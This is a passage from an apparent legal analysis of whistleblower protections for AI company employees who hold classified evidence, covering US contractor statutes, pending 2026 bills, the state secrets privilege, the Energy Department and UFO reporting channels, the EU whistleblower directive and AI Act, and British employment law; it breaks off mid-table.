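The exclusion also depends on which agencies her employer has contracts with. The engineer whose managers are ignoring the NSA's finding about their model arguably loses protection under both statutes if her company has an NSA contract, because her report then "relates to an activity" of the NSA. If the company has a contract with the Commerce Department and none with an intelligence agency, the exclusion does not apply, and section 4712 could protect the same report. Congress had no obvious reason to want that difference.

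Under a savings clause, nothing in section 4712 may be read "to provide any rights to disclose classified information not otherwise provided by law". The 2013 act that added this clause applies the same wording to section 4701, and the U.S. Code prints that wording in a note after the section.

The clause leaves some reports containing classified information protected. For example, other law already allows an engineer on an Army contract to send a classified test result over a secure system to a cleared investigator in the Pentagon inspector general's office, so the company may not fire her for doing so. If she sends the same result to an investigator without a clearance, the company would argue that protecting her job amounts to giving her a right to disclose it. She could reply that the law can protect her job without giving her that right. The company would probably win, since the clause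 would otherwise have very little effect.

The clause mentions only classified information, and neither statute limits protection to "lawful" reports. An engineer who shows export-controlled code to her company's foreign-born compliance officer might commit an export offence, but nothing in the text of either statute takes away her protection for that reason. Her employer could still try to prove that it would have fired anyone for the same breach.

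| Employee | Report | Does section 4701 or 4712 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester on a Navy contract | Faked test results, to the Pentagon's inspector general | Yes |
| Engineer on a consumer model at a company with a civilian contract | Specific danger to public health, to a Member of Congress | Probably |
| Engineer at a company that deals with the government only through the voluntary testing framework | The same danger, to the same Member | No, unless the arrangement counts as a contract or grant |
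| Engineer adapting a model for the NSA | Danger discovered in that work, to anyone | No |
| Engineer on an Army supply contract at a company that also works for the NSA | Gross waste on the Army contract, to the official who manages it | Yes, if the waste has no connection with an intelligence agency |
| Any of these employees | Anything, to a reporter | No |

### The November 2026 order on requests from Congress

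On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency "immediately" about any congressional request concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts. One of the order's stated aims is to prevent "unauthorized disclosure, including to members of Congress", according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*.

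The order does not mention employees and cannot override the two statutes, as the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out. But a worried company might tell its staff to send all contact with Congress through its lawyers, and the article warns that such a policy, if carelessly written, could restrict rights that employees cannot waive. The company may still remind employees of their duties regarding classified and export-controlled information.

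A company might also claim that the government made it retaliate. Under both statutes, a company may not punish an employee at an official's request unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" (a binding order) within the official's authority. Suppose an engineer tells a House committee that a model built for the Army fails its safety tests, and a White House official instructs the company to take her off the project. No court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could meet the exception. The company's case looks weak, because the order concerns withholding communications and doesn't authorize anyone to punish staff.

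### The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act

Both chambers have passed different versions of a bill that would abolish this exception. The Senate passed its first version, S. 874, on 29 April 2026. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) was meant to strengthen the ban on waiving rights under section 4701, but it replaced the wrong paragraph because Congress had renumbered the section in 2024. It would have deleted the rule on burdens of proof, which helps employees, and left the old ban on waivers unchanged.

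On 21 May the Senate passed a second bill, S. 4631, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its text is almost identical to the first bill's but replaces the correct paragraph (Congressional Record, 21 May 2026). The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Opening the debate, Representative Eric Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record, 2026).

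| Issue | Current law | House version (H.R. 5578) | Senate version (S. 4631) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies and work for them | Excluded | Still excluded | Exclusion deleted |
| Refusing an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Retaliation at an official's request | Forbidden, except under a binding order within the official's authority | Officials have no authority to request it | Same as House |
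| Agreement, made before a dispute, to go to arbitration | Not mentioned | Cannot waive the right to sue | Same as House |
| Right to disclose classified information | None created | No change | No change |

The arbitration change matters because many companies make new staff agree to settle disputes privately. The current statutes already forbid employees to waive their "rights and remedies", but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) a federal appeals court sent a contractor employee's claim under section 4712 to arbitration.

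The right to refuse an illegal order is narrower than its sponsor suggested. Senator Gary Peters told the Senate that it would protect employees who refuse to do something "that they believe is illegal". The text covers only orders that "would require" a violation and does not mention belief. If an engineer refuses an order to move test results onto an unsecured system because she wrongly thinks they are classified, the company could fire her and argue that the order was legal.

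Both versions would protect contractors themselves as well as their staff. A small AI firm could complain if a larger contractor dropped it for talking to an inspector general. The remedies would still apply only against contractors and grant recipients, so the change would not help a company that loses its government contract for answering questions from Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University who considers Executive Order 14438 unconstitutional, made the same point about existing whistleblower law.

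The Senate's deletion of the intelligence exclusion would make the most difference to AI staff with classified evidence. The engineer adapting a model for the NSA could take her claim to a jury, and she could report to any Member of Congress, whereas section 3234 lists only members of the intelligence committees. The savings clause would then be the only provision in these statutes that deals with her classified information, and it would not specify which Members may lawfully receive it. The Senate text also lists intelligence agencies as examples of contractors, when the drafters presumably meant companies that work for those agencies.

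After the House vote, FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explained that the two chambers must agree on one text before the bill can go to the President. Congress had not amended the statutes by late November, and the bills will lapse in early January 2027 if it does not finish them.

### A company's duty to report security incidents

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want AI contractors to report problems themselves. On 29 September 2026 they introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

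These contractors would have to report known or suspected incidents affecting the security of their models, such as espionage, sabotage or the theft of model weights. They would also have to describe how they vet staff, control access and guard against insider threats, and recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that presented an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

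The reporting system grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). The bill would set deadlines of three days for reporting security breaches and seven days for reporting concerning model behaviour, according to Defense One (2026). The second deadline is more relevant to most AI whistleblowers, who tend to worry more about a model's behaviour than about its theft.

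A company's duty to report has one clear advantage over an employee's right to report, because the company must report even if every employee is too frightened to speak. But its managers, whose mistakes may have caused the incident, decide whether it is serious enough to report and how to describe it. Under S. 5601 the company would report to the Pentagon, which is its customer, while an employee with a right to report can choose an inspector general or a Member of Congress.

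The bill would indirectly protect more of what employees report. Its duties would take effect through Pentagon regulations, so a company that hid a theft would be violating a regulation related to its contract. Section 4701 would then protect an engineer who told the inspector general about the theft, which it might not do today.

It could also put her at risk. In an October letter to the Defense Secretary and the White House budget director, Banks asked how AI companies control employees' access, and warned that malicious insiders could reveal confidential military uses of AI or steal weights (IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*). In the company's access logs, an engineer who copies test results for an inspector general can look much like one of these insiders. Her managers might report her to the Pentagon within 72 hours, perhaps in good faith. No provision of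 the bill that The Vanguard USA describes would protect her. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating that copying records for a protected report is not in itself an incident.

A draft of the House's annual defence bill took a different approach, proposing a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents that would include "protected disclosures", according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Wiley found the programme's other details vague.

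### When the evidence is a state secret

An employee with a valid claim may still lose if the government uses the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, and it can join a lawsuit between an employee and her company to claim it.

The Supreme Court set out the procedure for claiming the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence, but once the judge accepts the claim, no amount of need can overcome it.

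The lawsuit then continues without the evidence, but a judge will dismiss it if the employee cannot prove her case any other way, if the company needs the evidence to present a valid defence, or if the trial itself would be too likely to reveal the secret.

Sibel Edmonds lost her lawsuit against the Justice Department because of the state secrets privilege. The FBI hired her as a contract translator soon after the attacks of September 2001. She complained to managers about poor work and security lapses, and alleged that a colleague had ties to a group under surveillance. The FBI ended her contract in March 2002, and she sued. Attorney General John Ashcroft asserted the privilege that October. In July 2004 Judge Reggie Walton dismissed the case "with great consternation", finding that both proving her claims and defending against them would require secret information.

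Six months later, the Justice Department's inspector general published an unclassified summary of his investigation. He found that other evidence supported many of her allegations about the colleague, and that her complaints were at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision to end her contract. Under sections 4701 and 4712, an employee has to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor before the burden shifts to her employer. In 2005, an appeals court still upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit.

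Edmonds sued the government, but the privilege works the same way when the defendant is a company. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary over its alleged part in the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The government joined the case and asserted the privilege before the company had answered the complaint. An appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal by six votes to five.

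An AI engineer's greatest risk may be losing a case that she could have proved. She might have unclassified emails in which her managers say they want her gone because she went to Congress. If the company replies that it fired her over something in a classified Army file, and the government withholds the file, a judge may dismiss her claim because the company cannot present its defence. The judge can guard against invented excuses by reading the file privately to check that the defence is valid, but the engineer's lawyer will probably never see the file.

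Sections 4701 and 4712 partly avoid this problem because an inspector general investigates before anyone goes to court. Cleared investigators can read the file, and the head of the agency can order the company to reinstate her without a public trial. S. 1792 would instead send her to the Labor Department, whose investigators may not have clearances. But at the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense could refuse to order her reinstatement and then claim the privilege when she sues, and the refusal would be admissible as evidence against her.

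## Laws that authorise classified disclosures to named recipients

Under the contractor statutes, an engineer with classified evidence must work out for herself who may lawfully receive it. Two other federal laws name the recipients. A 1999 law covers people who work on nuclear weapons, and a 2022 law covers people who report on unidentified flying objects. Under a deeming clause in the 2022 law, a report through the official channel does not break secrecy law.

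### The Energy Department's programme for defence workers

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. Section 3164 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 required the department to protect defence staff who use classified information to report wrongdoing. Congress has since moved the section twice, first from 42 U.S.C. 7239 to Title 50 in 2003, then to section 6242 of Title 10 in December 2025. The entry for the original number in the U.S. Code (2024) contains only the word "Transferred" and a note on the section's history.

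The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, covers employees of the department and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department". The employee must reasonably believe that her information is direct and specific evidence of a violation of law or federal regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress about an important fact. She may give it to:

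- a member of the congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the agency that the information concerns;
- an employee of that committee who has the right clearance;
- the Energy Department's inspector general;
- the FBI;
- any other part of the government that the Energy Secretary has designated.

The programme could cover some AI staff. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the department's nuclear security agency to build a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Suppose an engineer at a company with a contract for such work sees classified logs showing that the filter often fails, and learns that officials told Congress it was reliable. She could take the logs to a cleared committee employee. If nobody had lied or broken a rule, she would have to show something like gross mismanagement, because the programme does not cover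 dangers to public health or safety.

#### The duty to protect the information

The employee must take "appropriate steps" to keep the information secure, and she must get the inspector general's guidance before she discloses anything. The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001) turned this into a procedure:

1. She gives the inspector general every document that has a classification marking, and any unmarked document on a sensitive subject. If she plans to speak instead, she describes in detail what she will say.
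2. Classification officials decide whether the information is secret.
3. The inspector general finds out whether her chosen recipient has the necessary clearance.
4. She makes the disclosure, following the security rules.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001) sets out detailed security rules for these disclosures. For example, a whistleblower may use only approved computers and copiers, and the recipient must have both a clearance and a need to know.

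By the time the whistleblower speaks, officials have confirmed that the recipient may hear the information. The law does not explicitly exempt her disclosure from criminal liability, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to show that she wilfully gave secrets to someone not entitled to receive them.

The procedure also has drawbacks. Neither the statute nor the rules set a deadline for the inspector general's advice. The inspector general must protect the whistleblower's identity but must coordinate the disclosure with any other agency that produced the information. If her evidence is an NSA assessment and her complaint is about the NSA, the NSA may learn of the complaint before Congress does.

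#### The remedy

An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, an internal tribunal. The office investigates and reports to the Energy Secretary unless its director finds the complaint frivolous. If the Secretary decides that a contractor retaliated, the Secretary must order it to remedy the retaliation and can sue if it refuses. The statute gives the employee no right to sue, so her remedy depends on the Secretary, whose department she may have embarrassed.

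### How the programme has worked

Joseph Carson, an Energy Department safety engineer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, filed the first complaint in March 2000. He alleged that a senior security official had denied him a new post in retaliation for his reports to Congress and the inspector general. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed the complaint as frivolous that June in *Joseph P. Carson* (2000). Carson had disclosed nothing classified and had made his reports about the official before the law took effect, so he would probably have lost under any reading of the law.

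The tribunal's reasoning was more worrying than the result because it held, relying on a congressional conference report, that the programme covers only information "relating to the protection of classified information". On that reading, an employee could report that a laboratory leaves its safes unlocked, but perhaps not that a secret test of a weapon component was faked. Neither the statute nor the department's 2001 rules contain those words, and the statute covers "classified or other information" that shows wrongdoing. An employee today would have a good argument that the tribunal read the law too narrowly, but she would have to make it to the same tribunal.

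Few people seem to use the programme for classified disclosures. The Department of Energy's *Office of Hearings and Appeals Annual Report 2020* (2021) records 13 whistleblowers for the year, all of whom had complained under section 4712 or Part 708, the department's general rule for contractors. The report does not mention the programme, although the department includes it in a public list of employee protections.

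Part 708 has its own exclusion for secrets, which produced an odd result in the case of James Doyle, a nuclear policy specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2013 a laboratory reviewer cleared one of his articles for publication. Days later, after a journal had published it, the laboratory's chief classification officer decided part of it was classified. Doyle challenged that decision and said the laboratory retaliated, including by suspending one of his clearances.

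An official dismissed James Doyle's complaint because Part 708 does not cover employees who improperly reveal classified information "in the course of a covered disclosure". On appeal, the tribunal held that this exclusion did not apply to Doyle, since he had written for a journal and the rule concerns disclosures to officials and employers (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014)). Read literally, the exclusion is therefore harder on someone who improperly reveals classified information while making a disclosure to a Member of Congress than on someone who publishes it. Doyle still lost, because the tribunal thought that a debatable misuse of classification guidance was not a "substantial violation" of any rule.

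The department's wider record gives employees little reason for confidence. GAO's audit *Department of Energy* (2016) examined 87 whistleblower case files and found that the department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. Employees struggled to use Part 708 without a lawyer. One contractor allegedly fired a woman for cooperating with the auditors. The department has since made it clearer that it can fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety.

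### The general nuclear safety law

Most nuclear workers who report a safety problem rely on section 5851 of Title 42, which dates from 1978. The law covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the companies it licenses and their contractors. In 1992 Congress extended it to many Energy Department contractors. This would protect tens of thousands of workers at weapons plants, according to one contemporary account reported in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. The law still excludes contractors on the Navy's reactor programme.

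| | Energy Department programme | Section 5851 |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee may do | Disclose evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse or lies to Congress | Report a violation of the nuclear energy laws, refuse to take part in one, testify, or help in a proceeding |
| Classified information | Covered, if she follows the security procedure | No special rule |
| Where she complains | The department's own tribunal | Labor Department, within 180 days |
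| Who decides | Energy Secretary | Labor Secretary, or a federal court if there is no final decision within a year |

The remedy in section 5851 is much better, because the Labor Department is independent of the agency that runs the weapons plants, and the employee can eventually go to court. But the section doesn't specify where an employee can take classified information.

The U.S. Code's *Employee protection* indirectly excludes some disclosures of classified information. An employee loses protection if, without direction from her employer, she "deliberately causes a violation" of the Atomic Energy Act, which contains the rules on Restricted Data. Suppose an engineer at a covered contractor discovers that its AI model gives users details of a nuclear bomb design. She may tell her manager that this is happening. But if she deliberately emails the design to a manager who she knows has no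 clearance, she probably violates the Act herself and loses her protection. This exception does not cover ordinary classified information, which is secret under an executive order rather than the Act.

Vera English, a technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, ran into both this rule and the deadline. In 1984, after managers ignored her complaints about radioactive spills, she left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape to prove her point. The company accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, and she lost her job. A Labor Department judge found that the company had retaliated, but the department dismissed her claim because she had missed the deadline, which was then 30 days. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court let her pursue a claim under state law instead. Congress extended the deadline to 180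 days in 1992.

### The law on unidentified anomalous phenomena

Congress went much further for people who report "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the official term for UFOs. Some members suspected that the Pentagon was hiding programmes to recover and copy crashed craft, and that secrecy agreements were keeping witnesses quiet. Congress enacted section 3373b of Title 50 in December 2022 to let those witnesses talk. Its text appears in the U.S. Code's *Support for and oversight of Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Task Force*.

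#### The secure mechanism

The Secretary of Defense must set up "a secure mechanism for authorized reporting" through the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena. People may report an event or any related programme run by an agency or its contractors. Cleared staff must run the mechanism and prevent leaks of military and intelligence secrets. They must normally share reports with the office's own analysts and scientists, whatever the reports' classification.

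If a report concerns a restricted programme that nobody has "explicitly and clearly" reported to Congress's defence or intelligence committees, the Secretary must also notify those committees and the congressional leaders about the report within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin only when officials determine that the report meets this description, and the section sets no deadline for that determination.

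#### The deeming clause

A report is an "authorized disclosure" if someone makes it "through, and in compliance with," the mechanism. The person need not allege wrongdoing. Three rules then apply to the disclosure:

- No nondisclosure agreement that the person entered into restricts it.
- The law deems it to comply with regulations and orders issued under Executive Order 13526 or chapter 18 of the Atomic Energy Act.
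- It breaks neither section 798 of Title 18 nor any other law "relating to the disclosure of information".

The release covers any written or oral agreement that someone could interpret as a legal constraint on reporting, so it should include an employee's contract with a private company as well as the government's form.

The clause on Restricted Data is clumsier. It deems a report to comply with "regulations and orders" under Chapter 18, but that chapter consists mainly of crimes and penalties, which the clause does not clearly cover. The general wording of the third rule covers them.

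The AARO clause names section 798 of the Espionage Act, which covers codes and communications intelligence, but not section 793, which prosecutors use far more often against leakers. A court would very likely treat section 793's ban on passing on defence secrets as a law "relating to the disclosure of information". It is less clear whether that phrase includes laws against taking or keeping documents. A contractor who took a classified file home for a week before showing it to AARO might be immune for showing it but still face a charge under section 1924 for removing it. No court appears to have interpreted the clause.

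#### Reprisals and old secrecy agreements

Officials and contractors may not fire a person, or suspend or revoke her clearance, for an authorised disclosure. As with section 3234, she has no express right to sue, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence write the enforcement procedures. In a draft web page, AARO (2023) directed people who suffered reprisals to inspectors general.

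Congress also ordered agencies and contractors to search their records for secrecy agreements about the phenomena and to make any they found available to its committees. In its 2024 historical report, the Department of Defense said it had found no official agreements of this kind.

### How people have used the channel

The Pentagon was supposed to publish instructions by late June 2023, but it did not open its online form until 1 November (Clark, 2023, *DOD Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Office launches new reporting tool*). The form is only for initial contact with AARO. AARO tells people not to enter classified or export-controlled information, and offers to receive classified information in a secure location (*Submit A Report*).

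The office accepts less than the statute allows. The page limits programme reports to current or former government staff, service members and contractor personnel with direct knowledge. The draft instructions also told people not to pass on "secondhand information or hearsay". Immunity depends on complying with the mechanism, so someone who ignored such an instruction could not be sure of being immune.

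Memoranda released by AARO require its staff to treat information at the classification level the witness believes it has until they can check. Under the legal advice that the Department of Defense (2023) prepared for interviews, witnesses are released from their secrecy agreements "only during the course of our discussion" in the secure room. The agreements bind them again afterwards, so the release would not cover an important detail that a witness remembered later and reported by phone.

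AARO conducted dozens of interviews for its first historical report and planned a second volume on what it learned after the form opened, according to a Pentagon announcement in The Black Vault's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*. The channel has had some use, although its best-known potential witness did not use it.

#### David Grusch

David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, served on the Pentagon task force that studied the phenomena. Before section 3373b existed, he went to inspectors general with a claim that officials had concealed information from Congress. His lawyers said that in 2022 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found the claim credible and urgent.

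In July 2023 Grusch testified to a House subcommittee that people had told him of secret programmes to recover "non-human" craft. He acknowledged that much of his information came from interviews with others, according to IBTimes UK's *UFO Whistle-blower Testifies Congress Was Told Government Recovered 'Non-Human' Bodies*. Nobody has publicly verified his central claims. When members asked for names and places, he repeatedly said he could give them only in a secure room. Section 3373b did not help him at the hearing because it authorises disclosures to AARO, not to Congress.

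According to AARO's records, the office asked an associate of his and a Senate committee employee to persuade him to speak to it, and he agreed in November 2023 to an interview in Arlington, Virginia. AARO gave him a memorandum from the Pentagon official who oversees its most restricted programmes, confirming that the office could receive such information. He then declined, citing security concerns. In January 2024 AARO sent him another memorandum, from the office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to The Black Vault, which obtains and publishes government records, he had repeatedly questioned whether AARO had the legal authority to hear him.

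The wording of the statute seems to support AARO's view of its authority. But Grusch was accusing parts of the Pentagon of hiding programmes, and under the law he was expected to take his evidence to a Pentagon office. A cautious person might hesitate to do that even if every memorandum was correct. In June 2026 he was still pressing his case in public, accusing the Defense Intelligence Agency of obstructing Congress, while the Pentagon maintained it had found no verified evidence of extraterrestrial technology (Fox News' *UFO whistleblower claims billions in secret spending hidden from Congress*).

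### What an AI version would need

Congress could adapt section 3373b to cover an engineer who wants to report that her company is ignoring a classified finding about its AI model. It would have to name an office to receive her report. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre have the expertise, but they produce or use the assessments, so some complaints would be about them. An inspector general's office would be a better choice, as long as it hired people who know how to test AI models.

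Those people would need clearances for every kind of assessment they might receive, and a secure place to talk. Many AI researchers work around San Francisco, and a secure room in Washington would be of little use to an engineer with a release due within days. The law should require the office to keep secure rooms near the main AI companies.

The office would also have to publish instructions that a frightened person can follow without a lawyer. AARO sensibly takes an unclassified message first, but even the existence of an AI assessment may be classified, so the engineer's first message should contain only her name, her employer and a request to meet. The office should not copy AARO's rule on direct knowledge, because the engineer might fail it, having read the result of the agency's test but not run the test herself.

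The duty to inform Congress should have a deadline that officials cannot postpone by delaying a decision. For a credible report of imminent danger, 72 hours from the interview would be reasonable. If the office missed the deadline, the engineer should be able to go to the intelligence or armed services committees through their security staff, and the deeming clause should cover that visit too.

Some other wording in section 3373b would need to change. Its ban on reprisals applies to agencies, their contractors and grant recipients, so it might not bind an AI company that only takes part in the voluntary testing framework. The new law should cover all AI developers and let employees sue. It should name section 793 and the Restricted Data offences, and state whether it protects an employee who brings a document to the office. The safest rule would be that the employee brings no document but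 tells the staff where to find it, so that they can request it from the agency that wrote it.

### Objections to deeming clauses

Security officials might object that a deeming clause spreads secrets, and the risk is real. Agencies restrict their most sensitive information to short lists of people, and an office entitled to hear all of it would be an attractive target for foreign spies. A nervous witness may also reveal far more than her complaint requires. But telling a few cleared investigators in a secure room is much less risky than telling a reporter or an uncleared congressional aide, to whom she might otherwise turn. Congress could reduce the risk further by limiting the clause to information about AI dangers and telling investigators to stop a witness who strays from the subject. It should not make her immunity depend on disclosing only the minimum necessary, because she cannot judge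 that reliably in advance.

A related worry is that leakers would talk to the press and then file a report with AARO to protect themselves. The clause in section 3373b protects only the report, so the earlier leak would still be a crime.

A whistleblower could object that such a channel depends on the executive branch. The Energy Secretary decides whether the department's critics get a remedy, and AARO answers to the Secretary of Defense. Using an inspector general would help only partly, since the President can remove one, as Trump removed Michael Atkinson after the Ukraine complaint. This dependence seems to be the model's most serious problem, and it is why the engineer needs a direct route to the committees when the office fails to act. That route would revive the constitutional dispute over whether employees may take secrets to Congress without the President's permission, but Congress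 would be in a stronger position if the channel began inside the executive branch and gave it a fair chance to respond.

Another objection to the UFO law is that immunity encourages false reports. Investigators could spend months on rumours about a rogue model, and a rival or resentful colleague could make up a report. But a deeming clause excuses breaches of secrecy, not lies. AARO's form warns that knowingly false reports can lead to a fine or prison, and to the loss of a clearance. The instructions should say just as prominently that an honest mistake is not a crime, or the warning will deter careful people as well as dishonest ones. AI reports should also be easier to check than stories about craft recovered decades ago. If an engineer says that a model can break into a hospital network, investigators can obtain the model and test it.

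## The European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

The European Union excuses whistleblowers from most secrecy duties, but leaves each member state's rules on classified information in place. British law withdraws employment protection if the disclosure was a crime. Canada lets some people charged with revealing secrets argue at trial that they acted in the public interest.

The British rule concerns a worker's employment, while the Canadian rule concerns whether she can be imprisoned, so winning under one would not decide the issue covered by the other.

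### The European directive and classified information

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and network security. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and job applicants. To qualify for protection, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers.

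An employee may report inside her company or go straight to a national authority. She may go public if she has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases). She need not wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". If her employer treats her badly after she reports, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did.

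Article 21 also gives immunity from "liability of any kind" to a person who reports or goes public under the directive, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. According to the preamble, this includes criminal liability. The immunity is much broader than the American one for trade secrets, since it also bars claims for defamation, breach of copyright and breach of data protection rules. It does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a computer.

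Classified information is the main exception to the directive's protection for AI employees. Under Article 3, the directive "shall not affect the application of Union or national law" on protecting such information, and the immunity in Article 21(2) is subject to Article 3. Whether an employee commits a crime by revealing a classified test result therefore depends on her own country's secrecy law.

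The clause is less clear about whether her employer may punish her. She could argue that it may not, because secrecy law decides only whether she may be prosecuted. But some governments have excluded secret material from their whistleblower laws. France's law does not apply to information covered by national defence secrecy. Germany's 2023 law excludes most reports of classified information, with a narrow exception for internal reports of crimes when the information has the lowest level of classification.

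Such broad exclusions go further than the directive's purpose seems to require. The preamble refers to protecting classified information from "unauthorised access", and a report to a cleared official doesn't involve unauthorised access. But the directive does not require member states to provide a cleared official to receive such reports.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, limits how far states can punish people for disclosing secrets. Constantin Bucur, who worked for Romania's intelligence service, revealed at a press conference in 1996 that the service was tapping the phones of journalists and politicians, and played secret recordings. A Romanian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European court held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression, partly because he had no effective official channel for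 reporting the abuses and the public interest in them outweighed the harm to the service. An AI employee could cite the case at her trial, but she could not safely predict how a judge would weigh the public interest against the harm.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the same directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. This protection has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which has no exception for Article 87. An amendment that July postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change the date for whistleblower protection.

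The postponement still affects what they can report. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. An employee who complains today that such a system lacks the required safeguards may therefore be reporting something that is not yet an infringement, though she could reply that the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so an engineer at a company that builds advanced models has more to report.

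National law may also be out of date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A directive binds governments, and an employee generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If her country's whistleblower law protects only reports about a fixed list of EU laws, that list may not include the AI Act. She could then try the argument in AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive already covers product safety.

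According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who adapts a model solely for a defence ministry therefore has no infringement of the Act to report, even if her evidence is unclassified. If her company also sells the system to hospitals, the Act can apply to the civilian version.

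### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting channel for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. AIWI says three designated staff members receive the reports, and the office promises to acknowledge each within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

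The Commission's page on the tool does not mention classified information. Its promises of confidentiality concern the whistleblower's identity, and a system that protects her identity is not necessarily secure enough for state secrets. An engineer should assume that she is not allowed to upload a classified finding. A warning on the form would be an easy improvement, because the invitation to attach supporting documents could mislead someone frightened and in a hurry.

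A whistleblower may not need to disclose secret information, because the EU's AI Office can start from her account of the company's own tests and investigate for itself. The July amendments allow the office to inspect companies' premises in the EU and to order companies to give it access to AI systems within its remit.

People outside the EU may also use the tool, but AIWI notes that a California employee would get no EU protection from retaliation. She would also face greater risks under American law than if she reported at home, because uploading an NSA assessment would give American secrets to foreign officials, and uploading controlled code to a server in Europe could be an unlicensed export.

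### The British rule that a crime is never protected

In Britain, Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report wrongdoing. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a problem such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. She may tell her employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list, which also includes Members of Parliament. She may tell others, including reporters, under stricter conditions. For example, she may have to show that telling them was reasonable, and that she either told her employer first or was reporting an exceptionally serious problem.

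Section 43B(3) removes protection from any disclosure if the person "commits an offence by making it". This differs from both a content exclusion and the "lawful act" condition in the American AI bill. Under this test, neither a document's classification nor a breach of contract is enough by itself to remove protection. A confidentiality agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

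The section does not require a conviction, so an employment tribunal, like a civil jury under S. 1792, may have to decide whether the worker committed a crime. It would probably want strong evidence before finding that the worker did.

Section 193 excludes employment "for the purposes of" MI5 (domestic intelligence), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (signals intelligence). A company might argue that this phrase also covers its own engineers on a GCHQ contract. Under the Employment Tribunals Act 1996, a tribunal must also reject an unfair dismissal claim if the employer acted to safeguard national security.

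British tribunals can hear secret evidence by excluding the worker and her lawyer from part of a hearing while a cleared "special advocate" represents her interests. She may never learn exactly what the evidence was, which is seriously unfair. But an American judge who accepts a state secrets claim may have to dismiss the whole case, which is usually worse for an employee with a good claim.

### The Official Secrets Act 1989

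The crime most likely to trigger section 43B(3) in a case about classified AI tests is in the Official Secrets Act 1989. Its maximum penalty for a leak is two years in prison, and most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent. The Act treats people differently according to their position:

| Person | What prosecutors must prove about harm |
|---|---|
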